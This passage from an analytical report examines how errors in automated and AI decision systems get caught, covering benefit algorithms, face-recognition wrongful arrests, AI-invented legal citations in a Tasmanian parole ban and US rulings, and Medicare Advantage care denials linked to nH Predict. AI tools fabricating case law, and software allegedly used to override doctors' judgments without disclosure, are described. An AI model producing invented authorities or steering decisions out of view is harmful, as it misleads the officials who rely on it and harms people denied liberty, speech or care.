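The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had put the target group at about 18.3 million. New regulations also changed who qualified, so the fall does not measure the system's errors. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. These figures are one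 side's case. An excluded person's main remedy was another online process, which would have been of little use to someone without a phone or internet access.

The two organisations went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*). This goes further than criticising a faulty calculation, because it treats wrongful refusals as an intended result of the design.

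The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and gradually increase the grant. The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends such orders. Damons (2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones or digital skills, while the Treasury warned that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year. Most of that estimate is for a larger and more generous grant, not for fixing the bank check. Because the ruling combined the two, it gave the government a financial reason to fight changes that might have been affordable by themselves.

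Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not given judgment by 25 November. About 8 million people now receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The government's plans for a permanent replacement are also on hold until the court rules.

### From first warning to halt

The table measures each delay from a warning with a known date. Individuals had usually complained earlier, so the true delays are probably longer.

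| Practice | Dated warning | Halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, from the lawyers' advice | Late 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Robodebt, from Carney's first ruling | March 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years 8 months |
| Dutch childcare allowance | March 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
| South African grant checks | July 2023 | None by 25 November 2026 | At least 3 years 4 months |

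The Dutch figure is the roughest because Palmen's memo concerned one investigation, while the October 2019 ruling ended the strict recovery rule for everyone. The figure does not measure how long the model's discrimination lasted after someone first objected to it.

HMRC, by contrast, changed its child benefit checks within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It had put its checks in the wrong order, and could fix that without admitting that the whole policy was unlawful. The comparison is also biased towards long delays, because royal commissions rarely investigate systems that agencies repair within a month.

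Even so, better detection would have done little to shorten the Australian delay. The government had the correct legal analysis before it sent the first letter, and received it again from its own tribunal. But no one had both the power to stop the scheme and a reason to do so. The errors made the budget look better because each false debt counted as money recovered. A wrongly refused grant in South Africa likewise reduces spending. A manager who judged these systems by their savings would have thought they were succeeding, much like the lender with the falling default rate.

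Correcting individual decisions did not lead to a wider correction either. An agency could change that by requiring its lawyers to check, after every case they lose, how many other decisions rest on the same reasoning. For Robodebt, a search for debts that relied only on averages would have found hundreds of thousands.

### The UK's test on live claims

In November 2026 DWP was testing its model for selecting existing Universal Credit claims to review. These reviews can affect money that people already live on. DWP has given an assurance that staff will make the final decisions, but Dutch officials also made the final decisions, so the assurance means little without details of what staff see, what evidence they need before they stop a payment, and what happens when a claimant does not answer.

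Claimants who don't reply to a review are at particular risk, because DWP can suspend the payments of someone who fails to provide information. If the model selected 10,000 honest claimants and 2% of them missed the deadline, 200 people could lose money without anyone finding fraud. If DWP recorded those cases as correct selections, the model would appear to work better than it did. DWP could record failures to reply separately from confirmed errors, and try phoning claimants before it suspends their payments.

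Information about bias in the earlier tools became public slowly. In February 2024 DWP analysed its advances model internally and found statistically significant differences in selection by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this that December, when The Guardian reported on a redacted version that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained. The redactions hid which groups the model selected too often. DWP argued that the findings raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always made the decision. It gave results for age and nationality in its fuller assessment in 2025.

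DWP's decision to keep using the advances model while retraining it is easier to defend than it would be for reviews, where a claimant who is wrongly selected and misses a letter could lose the money for their rent. The new test could still reveal bias early if DWP includes randomly chosen claims, as it does for advances, and counts how often staff find nothing wrong in each group.

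## Inquiry and court records: arrests, parole and a military strike

In the benefits cases, the agency that relied on a wrong result usually also decided what to do about it. An arrest on a warrant in the US involves more people. Police gather evidence, a prosecutor files charges, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies an arrest, and the suspect then gets a lawyer. Even so, several people have gone to jail after face recognition software linked them to crimes in places they had never visited. Most of the details come from lawsuits that have not reached trial, so many are still allegations.

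### How a face search produces suspects

*First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Robert Dillon, a Florida man, filed against the police who had him arrested, explains how facial recognition works. Police start with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates in a gallery, often made from mugshots and driving licence photos, and returns a ranked list of candidates with similarity scores. A score of 93% is the software's own measure of how alike two templates are. It does not mean there is a 93% chance that the photos show the same person.

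Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search of a gallery of ten million faces will then produce about ten false matches. If the culprit is also in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. Otherwise, every candidate is wrong. With an even chance that he is in the gallery, a candidate picked at random from the list has less than a 5% chance of being the culprit.

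Florida's shared police database had more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so the same error rate would give nearly 40 false matches per search. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more culprits, especially when the probe image is blurred. If a system is set to return the closest faces however weak the resemblance, it will produce a list even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. A larger gallery also makes the wrong candidates more convincing, because the closest of ten million strangers looks more like the culprit than the closest of a thousand.

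This resemblance makes a common follow-up check less reliable. Police often show a witness the candidate's photo along with several "fillers", photos of people known to be innocent. The software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, but police choose the fillers for looking like the candidate, so even an innocent candidate is likely to be the closest to what the witness remembers. Dillon's complaint argues that a witness who picks an innocent candidate is only repeating the software's error.

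Suppose the search leaves a candidate with a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. A witness would pick a guilty man 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked would then raise the candidate's chance of guilt to 41%. But if the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 50% of the time, being picked would raise that chance only to 12%. An officer who still expects 41% is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's predictions.

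### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran a photo from a fake ID through their face search software. It returned Angela Lipps of Tennessee as a possible match, and West Fargo passed her name to Fargo's detectives. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photos.

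The software may have matched the ID photo correctly and still led police to the wrong woman, because a fraudster can put a stranger's picture on a fake ID. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, made the same point when he explained the mistake.

Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos. This was a weak check because it again relied on how she looked. Dillon's complaint cites average error rates of about 30% among professional face examiners in simulated searches. West Fargo police had the same lead but did not seek charges, because they thought the evidence was insufficient.

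The dates below come from the police timeline in Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Prosecutors charge Lipps and a judge issues a warrant | – |
| 14 July | Officers arrest her in Tennessee | 0 |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo | 108 |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in custody | 144 |
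| 12 December | Her lawyer tells prosecutors about evidence in her favour | 151 |
| 19 December | Police interview her for the first time | 158 |
| 23 December | She leaves jail | 162 |

Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was freed within 11 days of her lawyer raising the new evidence, so most of the delay came before anyone with the power to release her examined her alibi. The face match does not explain the whole delay. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) notes that, by her own complaint, Tennessee held her for months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. But she then spent 36 days in the county jail in Fargo before Fargo police knew she was there. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial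 intelligence*, Zibolski said the jail had no easy way to tell them. Officers now read the list of new prisoners every day.

Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) lists her main allegations: that Heck knew she did not match the physical description of the woman in the video, that he did not disclose that the search had used the photo on the fake ID, and that Fargo's police had no policy or training on face recognition. While in jail she could not pay her bills, and she lost her home, her car and her dog. No court has ruled on her claims, and the city declined to comment.

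The Fargo police first said, in March 2026, that they had used the right safeguards. They also named the wrong search system, one run by the state, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Zibolski then discovered where the match had come from, nearly three months after Lipps's release, and admitted errors. He still defended the process, because a prosecutor and a judge had both found enough evidence for a warrant. He apologised for any damage to the community's trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps, saying that the investigation was still open. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), one of her lawyers said that prosecutors had dropped the charges without formally stating that she was not involved.

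### Osorio, Dillon and Reno

A Kentucky case produced a clearer statement of the law. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused the request in November 2026. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

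He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, a rule that protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The ruling therefore establishes that such an arrest would be unlawful, but not that Kilmer made one. Other federal courts may follow the reasoning but do not have to.

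Dillon was arrested despite much contrary evidence. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at another agency ran a face search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match". According to the complaint, the image used in the search was probably a photo of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. The restaurant's manager had called the culprit a regular customer, but two months later she picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure.

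According to the complaint, the investigating officer had phoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a prominent scar on his face. The officer had also asked for licence plate records, which showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. This is weak evidence by itself, because plate readers do not photograph every car. But the officer allegedly left it out of the warrant application, along with the phone call, the distance and the detail about the regular customer, so the judge could not consider any of them.

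ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case within weeks of the August 2024 arrest, but that Dillon needed nearly a year to clear his record. The Jacksonville Beach police and the agency that ran the search declined to comment. The Pinellas County sheriff, whose office runs Florida's shared database, replied that the office's training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'" and that only the arresting officer was at fault. The original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version from July does not.

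A lawsuit against police in Reno, Nevada, involves a private organisation's security system. According to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), the department's liability will depend on officers' training.

### Why "lead only" policies did not prevent the arrests

Many police forces tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule when its officer sought the warrant for Dillon, and Osorio's complaint says Florence had one too. The Jacksonville Beach rule called matches "strictly investigative leads" but, according to Dillon's complaint, did not specify what other evidence an officer needed. An officer could therefore show the photo to a witness, get a confident identification and believe he had followed the rule.

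Warnings also got lost as results passed from one organisation to another. Zibolski said West Fargo had offered Lipps only as a potential suspect. Dillon's complaint alleges that the sergeant's email gave no warning about how to use the result and did not mention the other candidates. The investigating officer copied the "93% match" into his notes and then into the warrant application. A judge reading that application would see a precise number, but not the quality of the image or how many candidates were listed.

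The prosecutor and the judge both relied on the police account of the evidence, so they were weaker checks than Zibolski's defence suggests. In Osorio's case, Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified his suspect. Automation bias, which the experiments on reviewers measured, may help explain why officers trusted a match, but it does not explain why an officer would leave contrary evidence out of a sworn statement, as Dillon alleges one did.

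Supervisors could have checked whether officers followed the rule, but Dillon's complaint says none reviewed the match or the witness procedure. Fargo's senior officers did not know that West Fargo had a face search system. Under Fargo's new directive, described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), only criminal investigators may use face search, with a commander's approval. They must use state or federal systems, not those of other individual agencies, and the commander tracks every request. The restriction on systems would have kept West Fargo's result out of the case. But none of the five requirements covers what evidence an officer needs before an arrest, so a false match from the state's system could still lead to the same outcome.

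Detroit and Indiana have gone further, according to Dillon's complaint, by prohibiting arrests based only on a face match and a follow-up photo lineup. Police there must also find evidence that does not depend on appearance. In an interview with A&E, Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, compares a match to an anonymous tip, which police would check before acting. He says that in the Lipps case, police had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA and could have checked Lipps's alibi or sought phone location records.

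### The case for face search

Face search also solves crimes. After a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in 2018, Maryland police arrested a suspect who would not speak and used face search to identify him. New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* (2019), a New York Times article, that detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which gave 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. An arrest does not prove that the match was correct, but it is unlikely that most of these arrests were mistakes, and some of the culprits might otherwise have gone free.

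The software can be very accurate with good photos. NIST reported in 2018 that the best algorithm it tested failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, compared with 4% in 2014. But this figure covers only searches for people whose photos were in the database, so it doesn't measure how often the software offers an innocent person when the culprit is absent. Surveillance images are also usually worse than the portraits and mugshots in such databases.

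Face recognition can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms, when comparing one photo with another, wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White ones. The gap was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. A police force therefore needs test results for the specific algorithm and match threshold it uses.

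Dillon's complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US that followed a face search. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photos. That is a small number compared with 998 arrests in one city in one year, but the true number is unknown because the count leaves out people who plead guilty to a minor charge or never learn that police used face recognition. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Florida police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information to challenge it.

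Police without face search also follow bad tips and trust mistaken witnesses, so banning it would not end wrongful arrests. The evidence supports a narrower change, because face search is most useful when police can easily test the result, as in Maryland, where the man was already in custody. The danger is greatest when police search millions of faces with a poor image and then check the result by asking someone whether the faces look alike.

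### Invented law in official documents

A wrong face match points to a real person, who can produce an alibi, but systems that write text can cite court cases that never existed. These false citations remain until someone tries to look up the cases.

In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania ordered Susan Neill-Fraser not to tell the media that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. She had served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner and had been on parole since 2022. In May 2025 the board extended the ban to statements through other people and on public platforms. The board relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, Ben Hancock, that cited earlier cases to support such a ban. *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander, says the Supreme Court of Tasmania heard that those cases did not exist and were "AI hallucinations".

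The error emerged because Neill-Fraser had lawyers. The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal charity, first took her case to court in April 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), her lawyers told the court in August 2026 that the cited cases were fictitious, and the board withdrew the ban on 25 August. Justice Stephen Estcourt formally lifted it three weeks later. The ban had lasted 20 months, although anyone with access to a legal database could have checked the citations in minutes.

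The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* gives Estcourt's reasons for his ruling as a lack of procedural fairness, legal unreasonableness and uncertainty about what the ban covered, so the ruling did not rest on the fake cases alone. The board might therefore have imposed an unlawful ban even without AI. The ruling did not affect Neill-Fraser's conviction, which the courts have repeatedly upheld.

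Few people on parole could have done the same. Sarah Schwartz, the centre's legal director, told Banks (2026), in *AI injustice*, that parole decisions happen largely behind closed doors, so an error may never be discovered unless someone can afford to challenge it. Felicity Bell, a legal academic, describes a "verification drift" in which busy people check AI-written material less carefully the more often it seems useful. The board has not publicly explained how the cases got into the document, so it is not known whether that happened here.

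The Tasmanian government has commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the parole board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the review will look for other cases in which the board received inaccurate AI-generated material. The officials running Robodebt made no such search after losing cases in the tribunal. The reviewers must not decide whether any individual broke a professional duty. Tasmania's Supreme Court has issued new guidelines on generative AI, but they cover documents prepared for court proceedings, not a parole board's internal papers.

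Judges have made similar mistakes. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025 and explained why in letters that US Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Neals's ruling contained invented quotations and misreported the results of real cases, while Wingate's named people who were not parties to the lawsuit. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

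Neals withdrew his ruling after about three weeks and Wingate replaced his within days. In each case lawyers for one side read the ruling closely, had a reason to object and could write directly to the judge, who had the power to correct it. Those conditions make courts unusually good at catching this kind of error, as long as both sides have competent lawyers.

A divorce case in Georgia, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), shows how a false citation can gain authority as people copy it. The trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited two fictitious cases. When the wife appealed and pointed this out, the lawyer's reply cited 11 more cases that were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. If the wife had not appealed, the fake cases would have remained in a signed court order, where later readers would have had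 little reason to suspect them.

Something similar happens when a match score moves from an email to a warrant. Each person who copies it leaves out some of the doubt about it and adds the authority of their own office. As with the note in Dana's benefits file, correcting the first document does not correct the copies. Dillon's mugshot stayed online long after prosecutors dropped the charges.

### The strike on a school in Minab

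Early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. It is therefore not established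 that an AI output caused the deaths, but any such error would have had to be corrected before the strike to prevent them.

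## What appeals, recalls and incident reports count

Appeals, recalls and incident reports cover far more cases than courts and inquiries, which examine a few in depth. But they don't directly measure how often systems go wrong, because they count corrections, and the number of corrections depends on how many people noticed an error and acted on it as well as on how many errors there were.

### From overturned refusals to wrong ones

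Suppose an agency refuses 100 claims, ten people appeal and eight win. If the appeal body is always right, eight of those ten refusals were wrong and two were right. The appeal body didn't review the other 90, so the total number of wrong refusals is between 8 and 98.

The 80% success rate among appeals may differ from the error rate among all refusals, because people choose whether to appeal. If those with strong cases appeal more often, fewer than 80% of all refusals were wrong. But the people with the strongest cases may instead be the least able to appeal. Dana, whose letter went to her old address, might not know there was a decision to challenge.

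An agency can narrow the range by rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. With 10,000 refusals in the same proportions, between 800 and 9,800 are wrong. If the agency rechecks 200 of the 9,000 unappealed refusals and finds 30 mistakes, its best estimate is 1,350 mistakes among the 9,000 and 2,150 overall. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 1,700 to 2,700.

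### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to private Medicare Advantage plans, which often require the insurer to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorisation). The health policy organisation KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

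By these figures, insurers overturned about 380,000 refusals, and between 380,000 and 4 million were wrong. Even the lower number is uncertain because, as KFF points out, a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Experts checked the files and estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the file already held enough.

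If that rate applied to the whole programme in 2018, when insurers refused 1.5 million requests, about 195,000 refusals were wrong. Insurers overturned 86,193 refusals on appeal that year, so appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones, even if every successful appeal concerned a wrong refusal. Applying the success rate of appeals to all refusals would have given a much less accurate estimate than counting successful appeals. Insurers had overturned about 75% of appealed refusals in earlier years, which would have implied more than 1.1 million wrong refusals in 2018. The file review and the appeals process also differ in what they count as an error. If a doctor forgot to send a form, the file review would probably treat the refusal as correct, while an appeal with the form attached would succeed.

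The range also varies by type of care. The table adds figures for care after a hospital stay, which HHS OIG collected from 19 insurers for June 2024 and KFF compiled in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column uses the same calculation as the example of 100 claims.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
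|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

An insurer may also approve an appeal for reasons other than error. If it upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 nursing stays worth $16,000 each, roughly what Medicare pays on average, and approves all 180 that patients appeal. It still avoids paying about $13 million for the other 820, minus the cost of any care those patients receive instead. An appeal success rate near 100% could therefore come from careless refusals or from a policy of not contesting appeals.

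The newest figures are less useful for this purpose. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of appealed refusals. But insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, and nobody can calculate the range without it. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

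### The dispute over nH Predict

None of these figures separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. The nearest available comparison concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, software that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. HHS OIG reports in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing admission and refused 14% of them. Insurers that decided requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

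The gap could come from the software, stricter staff or a different mix of patients. The overturn rate doesn't isolate the software's effect either, because it was 95% across all the insurers and contractors. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor. Those data would allow fairer comparisons but wouldn't show whether a reviewer had seen an AI output.

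A Senate subcommittee examined internal documents. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its Democratic majority staff, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year as the company automated its process, according to Axios (2024). The timing suggests that automation contributed, but other changes in those years could also have raised the rate. AJMC's *Insurers AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* adds that naviHealth told the care coordinators who used nH Predict not to explain to providers how and why decisions were reached. Doctors who do not know that a prediction influenced a decision cannot argue on appeal that the prediction was wrong.

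The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to override doctors and refuse care. A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over all or some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. By mid-August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the suit could proceed on behalf of all affected members or whether the software had caused wrongful refusals.

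Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says that the tool is a guide for planning care, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objects that HHS OIG ignored missing paperwork and large variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay (Becker's, *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*). Missing paperwork could explain many successful appeals, but not the refusals in the 2019 sample where the file was already sufficient. UnitedHealth published a review of its own in November 2026, which found minor problems in how it writes its medical policies but did not examine how staff apply them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer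 policies ducks question of denials*).

### Recalls of medical devices

A recall can correct a product everywhere it is in use, whereas an appeal corrects one decision. In a recall, the manufacturer may repair the product or update its software rather than withdraw it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

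Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of the events took place within a year of clearance. That share may overstate the early risk, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. An estimate that allows for this still suggests that the risk is highest early on, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in their first year and another 3.1% recalled for the first time over the following two years. Correction could be slow. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

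Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Ren and colleagues instead looked at which problems appeared in safety reports about each device. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, reported for 12 of the 43.

Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires similarity to an existing product but no prospective testing on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren's data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link was much weaker after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device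 that combines software with hardware, the estimated risk of a recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Missing validation is a plausible warning sign, but neither study shows how many recalls, if any, requiring validation would prevent.

Whether a device included hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software may fail less often or less dangerously, or its failures may be harder to notice. Developers can also fix some failures through updates that they do not label as recalls.

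### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must submit them, and doctors and nurses may. Such reporting works reasonably well for a pump that overheats, because the nurse can see the fault, knows which machine caused it and can stop using it.

A scan that software wrongly labels normal looks the same on the screen as one it correctly labels normal. Suppose a program misses 100 cancers in a year. Radiologists catch 60 of them and see no harm to report. Some of the other 40 patients return with symptoms a year or two later, perhaps to another hospital, where the staff concentrate on treatment. To report the error, someone would have to find the old scan, see that the tumour was already visible, learn what the software had displayed and conclude that it had influenced the radiologist. If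 that happens for one patient, the database gains one report for 100 errors. If an update then doubles the missed cancers, a second report may arrive, but nobody would recognise it as a trend.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for all 903 devices. They found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they may have missed some reports because they searched by device and manufacturer name. Even so, a hospital should not take a lack of reports about its own software as evidence that it works well.

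### Databases of incidents and invented citations

Public incident databases cover many more uses of AI. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event. Most of these reports come from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news articles. Both are useful for finding examples of a kind of failure, but they depend on what journalists learn about and consider newsworthy. A wrongful arrest with a named victim is much more likely to appear than 10,000 small underpayments. Legal duties to report serious incidents could add cases that never reach the press.

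The database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has a narrower scope. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out mere accusations, with some exceptions, and does not try to count every false citation. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), by the legal software company Vaquill, counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 10 October.

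This rise does not show that AI systems, or the lawyers who use them, became less accurate. The expected number of entries is

*N* = *u* × *e* × *d*,

where *u* is the number of filings written with AI, *e* is the share that contain an invented citation, and *d* is the chance that a court notices and records it. Suppose lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings in one year, 2% contain a false citation and courts record 1% of those. The database gains 20 entries. The next year, lawyers use AI for a million filings, only 0.5% contain a false citation, and courts, now alert to the problem, record 4% of them. The database gains 200 entries, ten times as many, although the error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

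A single entry can also cover several errors. Cronkite News (2025) describes one decision, in an appeal over a refused Social Security claim in Arizona, in which the judge found 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

To estimate an error rate, researchers have to check outputs that they did not select for being wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 test that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up sources before answering. Those rates apply to the tools and questions tested, not to court filings, because a careful lawyer removes false citations before submitting a document.

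### Which errors go uncounted

Invented citations in legal documents are among the easiest errors to count, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them and a named person signed the document. A refused nursing stay is also easy to see, and the patient or doctor has a strong reason to appeal, yet more than four in five of these refusals are not appealed.

The health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs met none of these conditions. A patient it ranked too low received no refusal letter and probably did not know that the score or the extra help existed, so the error would have produced almost no appeals even though it affected many people. Appeals also miss wrong approvals, losses too small to dispute, and biases that are visible only when someone compares many decisions.

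The number of appeals can also fall while the errors continue. If an agency moves its appeals online, as South Africa did for its grant, people without internet access may stop appealing. The agency's managers can tell whether decisions have improved only by rechecking some refusals that nobody challenged.

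## How systems are monitored after release, and what the law requires

Rechecking unchallenged refusals is one form of post-deployment monitoring, the repeated measurement of a system and its effects while it is in use. An organisation can also track the system's input data, its outputs, what reviewers do with those outputs and what happens to the people concerned.

### What an organisation can watch

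| Measurement | What a change may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Broken data feeds, new kinds of case | Errors in cases that look normal |
| Outputs | A jump in flags, overall or for one group | Wrong flags, if their number stays steady |
| Override rate | Reviewers trusting the system more or less | Whether the overrides are right |
| Outcomes by group | Actual errors and bias | Cases with no outcome label |
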